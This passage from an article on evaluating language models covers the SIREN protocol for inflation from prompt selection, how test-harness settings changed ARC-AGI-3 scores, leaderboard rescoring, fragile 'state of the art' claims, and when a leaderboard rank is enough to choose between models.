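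Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN to keep the two uses apart. (This is a different team from the one that built GSM1k.) It begins when the search for prompts has ended:

1. Fix the shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of tasks that played no part in the search, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
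4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives the margin of error, including the part that comes from choosing among prompts.

The team tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven open models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for prompts, random search and a program called DSPy. The table shows how far three kinds of report were, on average, from a reference score:

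| Questions and search method | Best prompt's score on the tasks that chose it | Best prompt chosen on one half and scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Luck adds less than the one to three points shown in the first column. The reference is the expected result of SIREN's weighting rule, which barely favors better prompts. Between a prompt that scores 40% and one that scores 30%, the rule divides the weight about 52 to 48. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best prompt may beat that average because it really is better.

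The middle column helps to separate the two. It also reports the best prompt's score, but only on tasks that weren't used to choose that prompt. The first two columns differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row, which is a better estimate of the inflation from double-dipping. Even that may be slightly high, since choosing the best prompt with half of the tasks is less reliable than choosing it with all of them.

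Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference mixes error with a difference between reporting rules, and they also compare each method with its own target. They use gentle weighting because it makes the intervals more reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In a simulation of that case, 95% intervals for a single winner contained the truth only 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version.

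A developer who will use only the best prompt should still report that prompt's score on fresh tasks, since SIREN's figure is for a mixture that nobody plans to use. A reader needs to know which tasks the developer used to choose the prompt, which they used to score it, and whether the two sets overlap.

### Check that the setup is the same

The software around a model can cause the largest differences between two scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, but it needed a special test setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

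ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference in a report on the previous model. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on which one it used:

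| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

At low effort, the standard and adapted setups produced scores 80 points apart. More effort raised scores greatly on the standard setup but hardly changed them on the adapted one. Comparing one model's adapted score with another model's standard score would mostly measure the difference in software.

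OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the adapted version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on the same two features. OpenAI points out that its own products use these features, so the higher score better reflects what customers get. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound for someone deciding whether to use the product. Comparing models from several developers under the same conditions requires the standard score. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

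Less visible choices also affect rankings. Many tests put a few solved examples in the prompt, and Li, Wu and colleagues warn in *Instance-level Randomization* that different examples suit different models, so using one fixed set can change the ranking. Scoring errors can also change rankings. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 entries on its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025 because its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places on the overall leaderboard.

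### What "state of the art" claims leave out

A lead that survives all these checks may still be narrower than the words used to announce it. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that "state of the art" suggests a model is better on most tasks and by a meaningful amount, whereas a leaderboard usually shows only that its average is highest. He compared pairs of top models on ten leaderboards, using three tests for the model with the better average:

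- **Size:** its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead from task to task.
- **Consistency:** it should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** reversing the order should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Here a "task" is a whole subject or dataset, not a single question. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU to 75% on a leaderboard for forecasting time series. On the MMLU leaderboard, the gap between first and second place was 0.07 percentage points.

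A difference between two models can be real and still fail these tests. On the time-series leaderboard, 65% of the pairs differed significantly by a standard test and 75% were fragile by Oh's definition, so at least 39% were both. The differences in those pairs were probably real, but the better model led on only some kinds of data. For a reader with one kind of data, that row of the results is more useful than the average. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, similarly found that rankings vary substantially between MMLU's subjects.

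Oh rejects the idea that more tasks would solve the problem. On MMLU, about as many pairs failed with 7 subjects as with all 57. But all three of his tests use ratios or proportions, which don't systematically grow with the number of tasks. More tasks can still show that a small lead is real, even though they don't make it large. For example, a lead that is 0.15 times its standard deviation from task to task fails Oh's size test on any benchmark, but it is 1.1 standard errors above zero with 57 independent tasks and three with 400.

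### When small leads add up

The strongest defense of leaderboards is that a model with a small lead on many benchmarks is probably better, even if no single lead is significant. Suppose A leads B by one point on each of sixteen benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. One such lead is weak evidence that A is better. But if the errors are independent, the average lead of one point has a standard error of only about 0.4, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Oh finds that a narrow but consistent lead can be robust, while a larger lead that depends on a few tasks can disappear when those tasks are removed.

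Combining benchmarks that measure the same skill can work much like using one longer test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that most of the benchmarks on an old Hugging Face leaderboard seemed to measure a similar property, although the paper's first one-factor model fitted poorly. Sixteen such benchmarks would measure that property precisely but give very little information about other skills.

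The argument fails if the leads share a cause other than ability. A scoring fault that favors one model, or training data that contains many of the test questions, can produce sixteen small leads as easily as one, and averaging the scores will not remove the effect. The argument also fails if the developer ran forty benchmarks and published only the sixteen it won, so the list of benchmarks has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

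Counting wins can also mislead, because it gives a short test as much weight as a long one, as the Open LLM Leaderboard's average does. In an example Miller invented, one model beats another by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions but loses by about three points on each of two other tests. A count of wins would favor the other model, but only the mathematics result is statistically significant, because one of the other tests has only 164 questions and the other has 250 questions translated into ten languages.

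### When a rank is enough

If two models cost the same and switching later is easy, the raw rank is usually good enough for choosing between them. In the opening example, A's two-point lead was not statistically significant, but if nothing else favors either model, there is about an 88% chance that A is better. Choosing A would score, on average, only about 0.1 points lower than always choosing the better model. A significance test protects against falsely claiming that one model is better, but someone who has to pick one of two similar models doesn't need to make that claim.

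A leaderboard can also separate groups of systems reliably when it can't identify the single best one. *What Comes Next?* compared 32 systems, and the top two scored 7.75 and 7.73, too close to separate. Twelve of the systems used large language models and twenty used smaller ones. In all 240 comparisons between the two groups, the system with the larger model won by a statistically significant margin, even after a correction for testing every possible pair of systems. Readers could therefore rely on the ranking to choose between a large and a small model.

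If the better model costs more, the buyer needs to know the size of its lead as well as its rank. Rank is also not enough when a model has to meet a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate, because even the best model on a list can fall short.

In those cases the leaderboard is most useful for making a shortlist of models, which the buyer can then test on tasks from their own work. This test can be short if only large differences matter. If two models get different results on 20% of the tasks, about 150 tasks are enough to detect a ten-point difference 80% of the time.
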